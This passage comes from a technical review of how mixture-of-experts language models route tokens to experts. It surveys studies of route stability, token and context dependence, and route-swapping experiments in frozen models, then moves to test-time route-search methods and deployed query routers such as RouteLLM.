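All these layers adjust a single solution, and none of them works out what would follow from different choices. A stack of ordinary attention layers may be able to do so. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the transformer that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The transformer treats each square of the board as a token. In some positions, the activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large causal effect on the network's choice, and some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior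 of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Processing several lines is closer to comparing alternatives than anything a single attention layer does, but it doesn't establish that the network scores the lines and picks the best. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that it calls "forgotten" and concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead.

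## What trained routers are observed to respond to

The simplest way to study a released model's router is to run text through the model and record which experts process each token. This requires no changes to the model and yields correlations between routes and properties of the text. Researchers have used such records to find out when in training the routes settle, and whether they depend on the token itself, its grammatical role, the topic or the meaning.

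### When routes settle

Developers can save checkpoints of a model during training and compare how they route the same text. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) did this in *StableMoE* for a BASE layer, which activates one expert per token. They checked a set of validation tokens every 500 steps in a 60,000-step run and recorded the last check at which each token's expert differed from its final one. That check came after the first fifth of training for 40.9% of the tokens, in the second half for 29.1%, and in the last fifth for 15.4%.

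Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, found that routes settled much earlier in their own model, which has 64 experts per layer with 8 active. They defined router saturation at checkpoint t as

saturation(t) = (1/N) Σ |Eᵢ(t) ∩ Eᵢ(T)| / k

where N is the number of tokens, Eᵢ(t) the set of k experts selected for token i at checkpoint t, and T the final checkpoint. If k is 2 and a token's experts were 1 and 2 at the earlier checkpoint but 1 and 3 at the end, the token contributes 0.5. Random routing in OLMoE would give 8/64, or 12.5%. After 1% of pretraining, saturation had already reached about 60% in some layers, and after 40% it reached about 80%. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. (*Router saturation* has a different meaning in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*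 (2025), which uses it for the entropy of the router's probabilities.)

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures treat brief changes differently. Suppose a token goes to expert 3 at 119 of 120 checks and to expert 5 only at check 100. Saturation counts the token as settled at every check but one, whereas Dai's measure puts its last change 83% of the way through training. The number of active experts also matters, since saturation rose more slowly when Muennighoff and colleagues looked only at the top-scoring expert than when they looked at the top eight. Late changes remain a concern, and *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proposes to reduce them by letting similar tokens influence each other's routes.

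The strongest claim that routing settles early comes from Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*. They compared checkpoints of a model with 32 experts per MoE layer and found that tokens such as "ed" and "an" kept almost exactly the same expert preferences, even though the developers had meanwhile reduced the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective. They inferred that the routes had probably settled around the warm-up stage at the start of training. However, the checkpoints were 200 billion tokens apart in a run of about 1.1 trillion, too far apart to date the settling that precisely. A token's average preferences can also stay the same while individual occurrences of it switch experts.

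Early settling is weak evidence that the router follows a fixed rule rather than comparing experts. The experts in OLMoE kept learning for the remaining 99% of pretraining, and if the router had compared their outputs, more of its choices might have changed as they improved. But an expert that keeps receiving a token gets better at processing it, so a router that did compare experts might also keep choosing the same one. Xue and colleagues suggest that a similar feedback causes the stability, in which sending a token to an unfamiliar expert raises the loss and training then pushes the token back to its usual expert.

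In OpenMoE, the early division of work led to dropped tokens, because each expert could process only a limited number and the layer dropped any excess. The learned balance kept losses low on ordinary pretraining text but did not carry over to text unlike the training data. Many tokens were lost on conversations and multilingual text, mostly late in the sequence. Fine-tuning on conversations made no significant difference.

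### Token identity and parts of speech

Xue and colleagues also concluded that OpenMoE routes tokens mainly by their ID, whatever the context. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". Expert 31 often received "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had". Routing by token ID could also explain apparent specialization in a subject. Mathematical text often went to expert 21, which the router also strongly favored for equals signs and line breaks. The researchers found the same dependence on token ID in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer.

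Dai and colleagues published a similar list of tokens for StableMoE, with one expert for adjectives, one for pronouns and one for conjunctions. StableMoE's final router can't respond to context, because it receives only a word embedding, which is the same for every occurrence of a token. The list therefore shows that a learned partition by token ID alone can resemble grammatical categories.

OLMoE gives a more detailed picture. Muennighoff and colleagues defined the vocabulary specialization of expert E for token x as

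(number of times x goes to E) / (number of times x occurs)

If only the top-scoring expert is counted, random routing would send a token to any given expert 1/64 of the time, or 1.6%. In layer 7, one expert received "Jesus" 98% of the time and "Holy" 80%, while another received "brother" 91% of the time and "daughter" 78%. When the calculation used the next token instead of the current one, it showed that routing in later layers followed the token the model was about to predict more closely than the token it had just read. A lookup table by token ID could not produce this pattern, because the prediction depends on the preceding text.

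Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested six models on 5,000 English sentences with part-of-speech labels on every word. For each part of speech and each layer, they calculated what share of the tokens went to the k experts that processed the most of them. They averaged these shares over layers and parts of speech to get a specialization score. They also trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech from its path alone, meaning the list of experts selected for it across all layers.

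| Model | Active experts | Specialization score | Score with uniform routing | Part of speech predicted from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

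An expert that handles many tokens of every kind raises the specialization score without being specialized. Antoine and colleagues therefore also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus, and the two differed in all six models. The pattern was strongest for punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5% of the punctuation.

The predictions from paths are harder to interpret. Guessing each written word's most common part of speech, without any routing data, was right 91% of the time, more often than predictions from any model's paths. Antoine and colleagues consider the paths impressive because the paths contain no explicit information about the word's form. But they assigned tokens to the training and test sets individually, so the same words could occur in both. The small network may have learned to recognize common words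 by their paths and recall their usual part of speech. A better test of grammar would use words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

### Why domains leave a faint trace

The experts in Mixtral, an MoE model, showed little specialization by subject, although people often imagine experts as specialists in medicine, law or mathematics. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) measured how the model's first, middle and last layers distributed tokens among experts, using text from The Pile, a collection drawn from many sources. Each expert's share of the tokens was very similar across physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems. The routing did show some syntactic regularity. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts.

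"Mixtral of Experts" reports how often two consecutive tokens had the same top expert. Random choice among the eight experts would give 12.5%. The figure was 13.6% to 14.9% in the first layer, depending on the source of the text, and 23.6% to 28.4% in the middle layer. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words in a shared context, so the increase after the first layer is a hint that Mixtral's routers respond to context, although tokens that belong to the same word could account for part of it.

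Muennighoff and colleagues found much clearer differences between domains in OLMoE. They measured the share of a domain's tokens for which a given expert was among the eight selected, so uniform routing would give 12.5%. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers. Generic web text was spread much more evenly across experts. On the same measure, Mixtral's experts stayed close to the 25% expected for two experts out of eight. Muennighoff's and Xue's teams both suspected that Mixtral's developers had started from copies of a single trained network, which would have left the experts too similar to specialize much.

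Mixtral's routers could still respond to meaning even though their distribution over experts is even across domains. For example, a layer with two experts and k = 1 could send "bank" to expert 1 and "interest" to expert 2 in texts about nature, and do the reverse in texts about finance. If both words are equally common, each expert gets half of these tokens in both domains, even though every token's route depends on the context.

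In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) provide evidence that real experts have mixed roles of this sort. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept. For every expert, they picked the 20 features that best predicted its selection, generated a description of each, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one cluster, while a random set of 20 would occupy about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, so experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each.

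Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why a single expert responds to a mix of features. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and the load-balancing loss spreads the tokens of a text about one subject across many experts. Their method counted each feature for only one expert, which may have made the experts look more varied than they are. Still, the mixed features helped a language model predict from a written explanation whether an expert would run. For gpt-oss-20b, explanations based on these features scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on the tokens that typically went to the expert. Token identity therefore accounts for only part of the routing in this model.

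### Meaning and context

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether routers send the same word to different experts when its meaning changes. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer with 8 active, and two versions of Mixtral. Each model was asked to define the word in its context, with the same wording for both sentences in a pair.

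Two models with different numbers of experts will share experts by chance at different rates. If a layer picks k of N experts at random twice, the expected overlap is k²/N, which is 0.25 experts for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 for Mixtral. Olson and colleagues corrected for this with

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

If two occurrences of "bank" share four of the eight experts that DeepSeek-R1 selects for each token, the score is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.48. A score of 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical routes.

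In all three models, overlap was lower when the senses differed (p < 0.0001). The difference was largest in the middle layers and greater in larger models. This contradicts Xue's view that routers trained from scratch largely ignore context. It also adds to Jiang's finding by showing that Mixtral's routing responds to word sense, even though it varies little by domain. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger effect in DeepSeek-R1 could come from its larger number of experts or its training method rather than its size. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are probably also more alike in topic, so the test doesn't fully separate word sense from topic.

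They also argued that DeepSeek-R1 has experts for styles of reasoning. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that words linked to forming hypotheses all tended to go to experts 11, 15, 81, 89 and 90. But experts 15 and 89 also appear throughout their lists for several other features. Without knowing how often those two experts run overall, we can't tell whether they specialize in reasoning.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested this report's running example, the word "bank", on a real network by comparing its routes in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Experts that appeared in both routes made up 14.3% of those that appeared in either in the first two of three routing steps, and 33.3% in the last. A single pair of phrases can't establish the paper's conclusion that routing is genuinely semantic, because two phrases with the same sense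 of "bank" might also have shared few experts.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, worked out which parts of a token's vector can affect a router's scores. Any part at right angles to every row of the router's matrix contributes zero to all the scores. The router in gpt-oss-20b has 32 rows, one per expert, so it can respond to at most 32 independent directions in a vector of 2,880 entries. The selected experts still process the whole vector.

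Across six models, information about the language, the token's identity and its position was mainly in the part of the router's input that cannot affect its output, especially in the middle layers. In gpt-oss-20b, one group of tokens with the same top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 contained "overseas" and Chinese words of the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths through the experts in a Python type annotation, before a list or explanation, and in a time of day.

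To check that these groups came from what the router reads, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey clustered tokens by the readable part of their vectors and, separately, by the unreadable part. Clusters based on the readable part grouped different words with a similar function, with an average of 4.3 different token IDs in a sample of ten tokens. Clusters based on the unreadable part averaged only 1.1, so they mostly contained repetitions of one word.

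These findings do not rule out an effect of token identity. Ye and his co-authors report that surface features return to the readable part in the earliest and final layers. Xue's description may also be right for OpenMoE, which is a very different model from gpt-oss-20b. In the newer models, the evidence suggests that routing depends on both token and context, with the token mattering most near the input and output and the context in between.

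Even there, a router may use the context crudely. According to Ye and co-authors, routers put most weight on the vector entries that already have the largest values. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Magnitude* that structure common to all tokens dominates these vectors. They trained models whose routers compare each token with a running average of the layer's vectors. Average accuracy on nine reasoning tests rose by 0.67 to 1.77 points, and the experts' boundaries matched linguistic categories more closely.

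### What a record of routes leaves out

A property of the text can predict a route without influencing it. In Ye's experiment, the part of the vector that has no effect on the router's scores still predicted the current layer's top expert with about 67% accuracy, because it was correlated with the part that does. A table of routes by topic or part of speech could mislead in the same way, because the router may be responding to something else that usually occurs with that topic or part of speech.

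Specialization can also occur within an expert, where routing records don't show it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons in each expert by importance and found that the ranking changed between domains, so routing alone doesn't explain the differences between domains. Two texts can therefore go to the same expert but rely on different neurons within it.

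A fixed rule is enough to make routing depend on meaning, although this dependence is often taken as a sign of intelligent selection. The toy MoE layer used one fixed matrix to send "bank" to different experts in the river and savings sentences. Real routers respond to much subtler conditions, such as the function of a colon, but they can also do this without comparing what the experts would do.

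A record of routes also cannot rule out that a layer compared the experts' results before choosing. Suppose that a second layer ran all four experts on every token and kept the pair that gave the best prediction. If training had made the ordinary router good enough to pick the same pairs on some set of texts, the two layers would leave identical records. Recording the rejected experts' scores would not help to judge the choice, since an ordinary router computes them without running the experts. For "the river bank", the record would list experts 1 and 3 even if expert 2 could have halved the loss. An experimenter would have to run expert 2 on the token and measure the result to find out.

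## Experiments that change the route in a frozen model

Yoon and colleagues ran experts that the router had rejected in four open models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They kept every weight fixed, replaced one token's route in one layer, and ran the rest of the forward pass. If another route with the same number of experts gives a better prediction, the router did not pick the best one available.

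### The standard route against 32 others

To score routes, the experimenters had each model solve problems and kept one solution with a correct final answer for each problem. The main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A route's score for a token is the probability that the model, using that route, gives to the next token in the solution.

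The alternative routes come from the router's own scores. For each token, Yoon and colleagues took the 32 experts with the highest scores s and formed a new route from

the k experts with the highest sᵢ + εᵢ

where each εᵢ is a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3. They drew 32 such routes per token. Each uses k experts, so it needs as much computation as the standard route.

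In the toy layer, the scores for "the river bank" were 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5, and the router selected experts 1 and 3. With this noise, about half of the draws would select the same pair, 29% experts 1 and 2, and 10% experts 1 and 4. The alternatives therefore still tend to include the experts that the router scored highly. They also cover few of the possible combinations, since there are more than ten million ways to pick 8 of 32 experts.

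The experimenters sorted the tokens into three groups by their average probability under the 32 alternatives. These are the results for the last MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50% to 90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
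| Gap | 0.2 points | 11.0 points | 20.4 points |
| Standard route is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard route is in the top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |

For most tokens, the route hardly matters. For a fragile token, a better route would raise the probability of the correct token from 40.2% to 60.6%, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.50, yet the router almost never selected the best route. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router matches tokens with useful routes when the prediction is easy, but that its choices are uninformative when the prediction is hard.

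The gap on fragile tokens was about as large on two other mathematics competitions (19.4 and 19.0 points) and on graduate-level science questions (21.2 points). In the last layers of the other models, the gap was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The gap was smaller in earlier layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle one. As Yoon and colleagues note, no later router can correct a poor choice in the last layer. The smaller gaps could mean that later layers compensate for a changed route, which is the kind of feedback that steering requires, or that early experts have less influence on the next token. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a model steers.

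### The hindsight in the best route

The experimenters identified the best route by checking which one gave the highest probability to a token they already knew. A router can't use this method because it has to choose a route before that token exists.

Suppose a sentence in a solution can continue equally well with "so" or "thus", and the standard route gives each word a probability of 0.5. Route A gives "so" 0.7 and "thus" 0.3, and route B does the reverse. Whichever word comes next, one of these two routes gave it 0.7, so the experiment records a gain of 20 points over the standard route. But a router has to choose before the next word is known, and it would gain nothing by switching to A or B. Always using either one would give an average loss of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the standard route.

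The gap also grows with the number of routes. If the probabilities under 33 equally good routes varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 21 points above the average. With 330 routes, it would be about 29 points above.

Another difficulty is that the models wrote the solutions themselves, using their standard routes. On average, no distribution has a lower loss on random samples than the one that produced them. So if the experimenters had kept every solution, and the models had sampled words at exactly their predicted probabilities, no rule for choosing routes in advance could have achieved a lower average loss than the standard routes. Keeping only correct solutions leaves some room for real improvement, because a better route would have made the right word more likely at points where the model could easily have written something wrong.

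Yoon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the measure may overstate the room for improvement where the next token was a lucky sample. The 20.4 points therefore mix the benefit of better routing with the benefit of knowing the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### First places and top tens

If the standard route were no different from the other 32, it would rank first on 3.0% of tokens and in the top ten on 30.3%. On Qwen3's fragile tokens, it ranked first on only 0.8% but in the top ten on 36.7%. A router that was simply bad at hard tokens should do worse than chance on both measures.

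A possible explanation, original to this report, is that the standard route lies at the centre of the routes it was compared with, since all 32 alternatives are noisy versions of it. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, independently of the others, the standard route would come first only if all 32 changes hurt, which has a probability of about one in four billion. It would come last just as rarely. The standard route could still be the most sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which changes would help.

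Even odds on every token can't be the whole explanation, because the standard route would then reach the top ten only 1% of the time. The actual rate was 36.7%, which implies that the odds vary and that on many fragile tokens most of the changes hurt. Together, the two figures fit a route that is usually somewhat better than a noisy copy of itself but seldom the best of 33. Confident tokens fit this account too. Their probability is already close to 100%, so noise can do little except lower it, and the standard route came first on 51.9% of them.

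The verdict of "uninformative" fits DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router better than OLMoE's. For OLMoE's fragile tokens, the standard route ranked first 6.4% of the time and in the top ten 59.0% of the time, both well above chance. It gave these tokens an average probability of 57.3%, while the alternatives averaged at most 50% by the experimenters' definition of the group. OLMoE's router therefore makes useful choices on these tokens. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the standard route ranked first 0.6% of the time and in the top ten 26.2% of the time, both below chance.

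A fairer test would draw a single alternative without looking at the next token and compare the average loss of the two routes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard route's probability stayed close to the average of the alternatives at every level of difficulty, so such a test would probably find little difference. That result would mean that the exact order of the router's highest-scoring experts matters little on average, but not that the router could have identified a much better route.

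### Training one router on better routes

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether a router can learn to choose the better routes in advance. The ordinary prediction loss gives no information about experts that did not run, so they built a training signal from routes they had tried. They updated only the router in the last layer, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters.

The method uses about 2,200 correct solutions per model. For every token with a loss above 0.1, it samples alternative routes and runs them. If the best one, r⁺, has a lower loss than the router's current choice, r⁻, the router trains on

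−Δ log σ(β log [π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)] − β log [π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻)])

Here Δ is the difference in loss between the two routes, σ is the sigmoid and β is 0.1. π₀(r) is the original router's probability for route r, and π(r) is the updated router's. Each is the product of the softmax probabilities of the route's experts. Minimizing this loss makes r⁺ more likely and r⁻ less likely than under the original router. If r⁻ uses experts 1 and 3 and r⁺ uses experts 1 and 2, the update raises expert 2's score, lowers expert 3's and leaves expert 1's unchanged.

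After the update, the model uses ordinary top-k routing with no search. Yoon and colleagues generated 160 answers to each of 90 competition problems and calculated pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. For both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, the updated router had a higher pass@K than the original at most values of K. They call the gains small and treat them as a minimal check that some improvement is possible. The 95% intervals for the two routers are separate at only some values of K. These intervals cover the random variation between answers but not the choice of problems, so they may understate the uncertainty.

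This test relies much less on hindsight, because the new router has to choose routes for problems whose answers it has never received. It therefore provides stronger evidence than the 20.4-point gap does that the original router could have done better with the same experts. The reason for the gain is less clear, because the training signal came from correct solutions. The router may have learned to make the model write more like its own successful attempts, rather than to correct specific routing mistakes.

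The update did not clearly improve predictions on the original model's solutions. Among fragile tokens, the router's own choice came first more often, rising from 0.6% to 1.9% of the time, but the average probability of the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Some of that drop may come from tokens moving between groups. Among confident tokens, the router's choice came first much less often, falling from 42.7% to 27.0% of the time. Despite these shifts, the average probability over all three groups barely changed, from about 89.6% to 89.8%, which is another reason not to treat how often the router's choice comes first as a measure of good routing.

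### Searching for a route during use

Some methods also adjust a router's choices at run time. *R2-T2* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) searches for better routes in models that answer questions about images. The same team adapted the approach to language models in *C3PO* (2025). *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that needs no example questions. All three methods keep the trained weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the numbers that determine the route.

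| | R2-T2 | C3PO | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Loss on five similar questions with known answers | Loss on three similar questions with known answers | Next-token loss on the text so far |
| What the search changes | The weights of six or seven experts | The last token's weights for 20 experts in each of the last five layers | One number per expert and layer, added to the router's score for every token |
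| Gradient steps | 10 | 10 | 5, repeated every 128 tokens |
| Computation, relative to the plain model | 6.8 times | 5.6 times | 4.2 times |
| Accuracy | 79.3% to 85.2% (MoAI-7B, one test) | 69.9% to 79.2% (OLMoE, six tests) | 50.9% to 53.6% (DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five tests) |

C3PO raised DeepSeek-MoE's average accuracy from 66.4% to 74.4%. Su and colleagues later measured C3PO's overhead on programming problems.

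R2-T2 and C3PO cannot use the loss on the current question x, because its answer is unknown. They look for similar questions xᵢ in a reference set, restricted to questions that the model answered correctly, and minimize

L(r) = Σ K(xᵢ, x) ℓ(f(xᵢ, r), yᵢ) / Σ K(xᵢ, x)

where r stands for the routing weights, f(xᵢ, r) is the model's answer to a similar question with those weights, ℓ is its loss against the known answer yᵢ, and K is larger for more similar questions. The search finds weights that work well for the neighbours, and the model then uses these weights for x.

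In one example from Li and colleagues, MoAI-7B was asked where a chair stood in relation to a tennis racket. Its router gave the most weight to an expert that relates image features to language, and the model answered wrongly. Optimizing the routing for similar questions, which were also about positions, shifted the most weight to an expert that uses an object detector's output, and the model then answered correctly. On two sets of questions about images, ten optimization steps corrected 28.1% of the wrong answers and made 2.3% of the right ones wrong.

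Running more optimization steps improved accuracy, but only up to about 10 steps. With C3PO, OLMoE's average accuracy was 74.2% after 3 steps, 76.9% after 5 and 79.2% after 10, and it was still 79.2% after 50. R2-T2 also levelled off after 10 steps. A search levels off like this as it approaches a solution, whereas an ordinary router returns the same scores every time its calculation is repeated.

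The search in C3PO mostly chose experts that the router had already ranked highly. When Li and colleagues let it adjust all 64 experts in a layer of OLMoE, 71.3% of the eight experts it chose were already in the router's top eight, so it replaced about two of them. The router's top 20 contained 99.8% of the chosen experts. Part of this agreement may arise because the search starts from the router's own weights.

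Li and colleagues also ran the gradient steps with the correct answer to the test question as the target. This raised average accuracy to 85.2% with OLMoE and 80.8% with DeepSeek-MoE, and they cite the gap of 10 to 20 points as evidence that the routers' choices are severely suboptimal. This makes the hindsight problem worse, because the search pushes the model directly towards the supplied answer. The R2-T2 paper includes the same comparison and calls it a "cheating setting". A useful control would be to push the model towards a wrong answer. If that succeeded equally often, the extra accuracy would measure how easily routing weights can steer the model, and would be weak evidence of the router's quality.

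The search over similar questions doesn't have this flaw, but it uses the answers to the reference questions, which the router never had. Other methods can use such examples too. When the researchers put similar questions and their answers into OLMoE's prompt, accuracy rose to 73.7%, which is lower than with C3PO.

Later tests of C3PO by other teams were less favourable. Su and colleagues gave it 100 reference examples per test and had the models write out solutions to programming and mathematics problems, among other tasks. C3PO lowered average accuracy for two of the three models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing by Analogy* that C3PO lowered OLMoE's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 27.3% to 24.2% but raised it from 46.8% to 48.0% on a general-knowledge test with about 1,800 reference examples.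 They attribute the difference to C3PO using only examples that the model already answers correctly, which leaves few when the reference set is small or hard. Both teams were promoting rival methods. The original experiments used thousands of reference questions, so C3PO's large gains may depend on having many suitable examples.

### Using the text as its own reference

Rewiring uses only the text that the model has already processed. Like the test-time training design of Tandon and colleagues, it learns from the known next tokens in that text. The method adds a vector δ to the router's scores in each layer and lowers

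L(δ) = −Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ, δ)

over the text so far. The vectors start at zero. The system first optimizes them on the prompt, generates 128 tokens with the adjusted scores, and then optimizes again on the longer text. Like the biases that DeepSeek uses for load balancing, δ shifts an expert's score by the same amount for every token. But it depends on how well the model predicts the current text.

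Su and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 2.6 for OLMoE and 1.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE. These gains depend on which layers the search changes. The method makes larger updates in layers whose routers concentrate their probability on few experts, which raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy from 50.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy was 50.7% when the search treated all layers alike and 49.8% when it changed randomly chosen layers. Optimizing the routes on the text so far is therefore not enough to improve the answers.

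After the first 128 tokens, part of the past text is the model's own writing, so lowering the loss on that text also makes the model's earlier wording more probable, whether or not it was correct. Results with gpt-oss-20b on 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition are consistent with this. When the model gave eight answers per problem and the most common one counted, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a gain of two problems. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the eight fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem. The model apparently became more consistent without finding more solutions, which is also how Su and colleagues interpret their results.

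The same computation could instead be used to generate more answers. On the two mathematics tests and the general knowledge test, DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 48.5% by itself, 50.3% with Rewiring and 51.1% when it generated three answers and took a majority vote. On the programming problems where Su and colleagues measured computation and running time, generating three answers took slightly fewer arithmetic operations than Rewiring but more time. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, so the search contributes something beyond voting.

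*Expert-Sample*, the method in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026), adds randomness to expert selection at run time where the router's choice is uncertain. This can produce more varied answers, but it becomes optimization only when something else, such as a vote or a checking program, compares them.

### Routes optimized in advance

kNN-MoE, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, does its optimization before anyone asks a question. It starts with a reference set of questions and correct answers. For each token, the system takes one gradient step on the routing scores in all layers at once, in the direction that makes the correct next token more probable. It then stores the vector that entered each router together with the improved scores.

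At run time, each router looks for the stored vector k that is most similar to its current input x and mixes the stored scores with its own:

final scores = (1 − λ) × router's scores + λ × stored scores

The weight λ is exp(−γ|x − k|²), which is 1 when x and k are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant γ sets how fast λ falls.

Suppose the closest case to the river vector has the stored scores 1.5, 1.8, 0.6 and −0.5, and the router's scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5. With a similarity of 0.8, the mixed scores are 1.60, 1.54, 0.68 and −0.50, so expert 2 replaces expert 3. With a similarity of 0.2, the mixed scores are 1.90, 0.76, 0.92 and −0.50, and the route stays the same.

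Over six tests combined, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 27.5% for OLMoE, from 43.3% to 43.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 52.9% to 53.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gains are small but statistically significant. A compressed version of the memory added 3.67% to the response time with 1,000 reference examples. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reference questions that have known answers and resemble the questions it will face.

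Training the routers on the same reference answers in the ordinary way, with the rest of the network frozen, lowered average accuracy below that of the unchanged model in all three cases. A possible explanation is that a router has to fit all the examples with one matrix, whereas a memory can store a separate correction for each example. On a medical test, kNN-MoE was most accurate when it used only the closest example instead of averaging several, which fits this explanation.

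With OLMoE, kNN-MoE helped mostly on questions that were hard for the plain model. On US medical licensing exam questions, accuracy rose by 6.3 points in the third with the highest perplexity and fell by 1.1 points in the third with the lowest. Like the experiment on fragile tokens, this suggests that routers have more room for improvement on unfamiliar inputs. The kNN-MoE result is better evidence of this, because the method selects routes without using the answers to the test questions.

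In Amos's terms, kNN-MoE is fully amortized because it never evaluates the objective once the memory is complete. Rewiring is semi-amortized because it takes gradient steps on the current text. R2-T2 and C3PO also optimize at run time, but they measure the loss on similar questions instead of the current one.

### What an improved route implies

If an added search improves a model's route, the router had not already found the best one. Yoon et al.'s updated router, C3PO's gains on its original tests and kNN-MoE's smaller gains support this conclusion, at least for hard inputs. They are evidence against the idea that a standard router already searches thoroughly.

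These experiments don't show that the router compares nothing, because a weak search leaves room for improvement just as a fixed rule does. A chess program that looks two moves ahead is already comparing moves, but it usually plays better when it looks ten moves ahead.

The added methods also use information that the router lacks. Suppose two experts each suit half of a group of questions, and nothing in the router's input distinguishes the halves. Even a router that made the best possible use of that input would pick the wrong expert half the time. C3PO could do better because it uses the answers to related questions. Rewiring is a cleaner test in this respect because it uses only text the model has already processed, but its gains were smaller and depended on how it weighted the layers.

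The order of computation is stronger evidence, because a router that scores experts before they run cannot compare their actual results. It could still be comparing learned estimates of how useful each expert will be, and poor estimates would produce the same kind of suboptimal routes.

Changing the objective distinguishes the added searches from the router more clearly. Replacing the reference answers in C3PO with wrong ones would make its gradient steps move the routing weights towards routes that produce wrong answers, but the frozen router would still return the same scores for the same input.

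## Routers and schedulers in deployed systems

Companies that serve language models also have to choose which model answers each query. A large model answers hard questions better, but using it for every question wastes money on the easy ones. The router that makes this choice is usually a separate program, so its operator can read its rule in the code and, in some designs, change the objective while the system runs.

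### Predicting the winner from preference data

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. Most of their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From about 65,000 comparisons, a router learns to estimate P(q), the probability that the strong model's answer to query q would win. It sends the query to the strong model if

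P(q) ≥ α

and to the weak model otherwise. The operator sets the threshold α, and a higher value saves more money.

The router makes its estimate before either model answers. Its training data contained only the prompts and which model won on each, not the models' answers.

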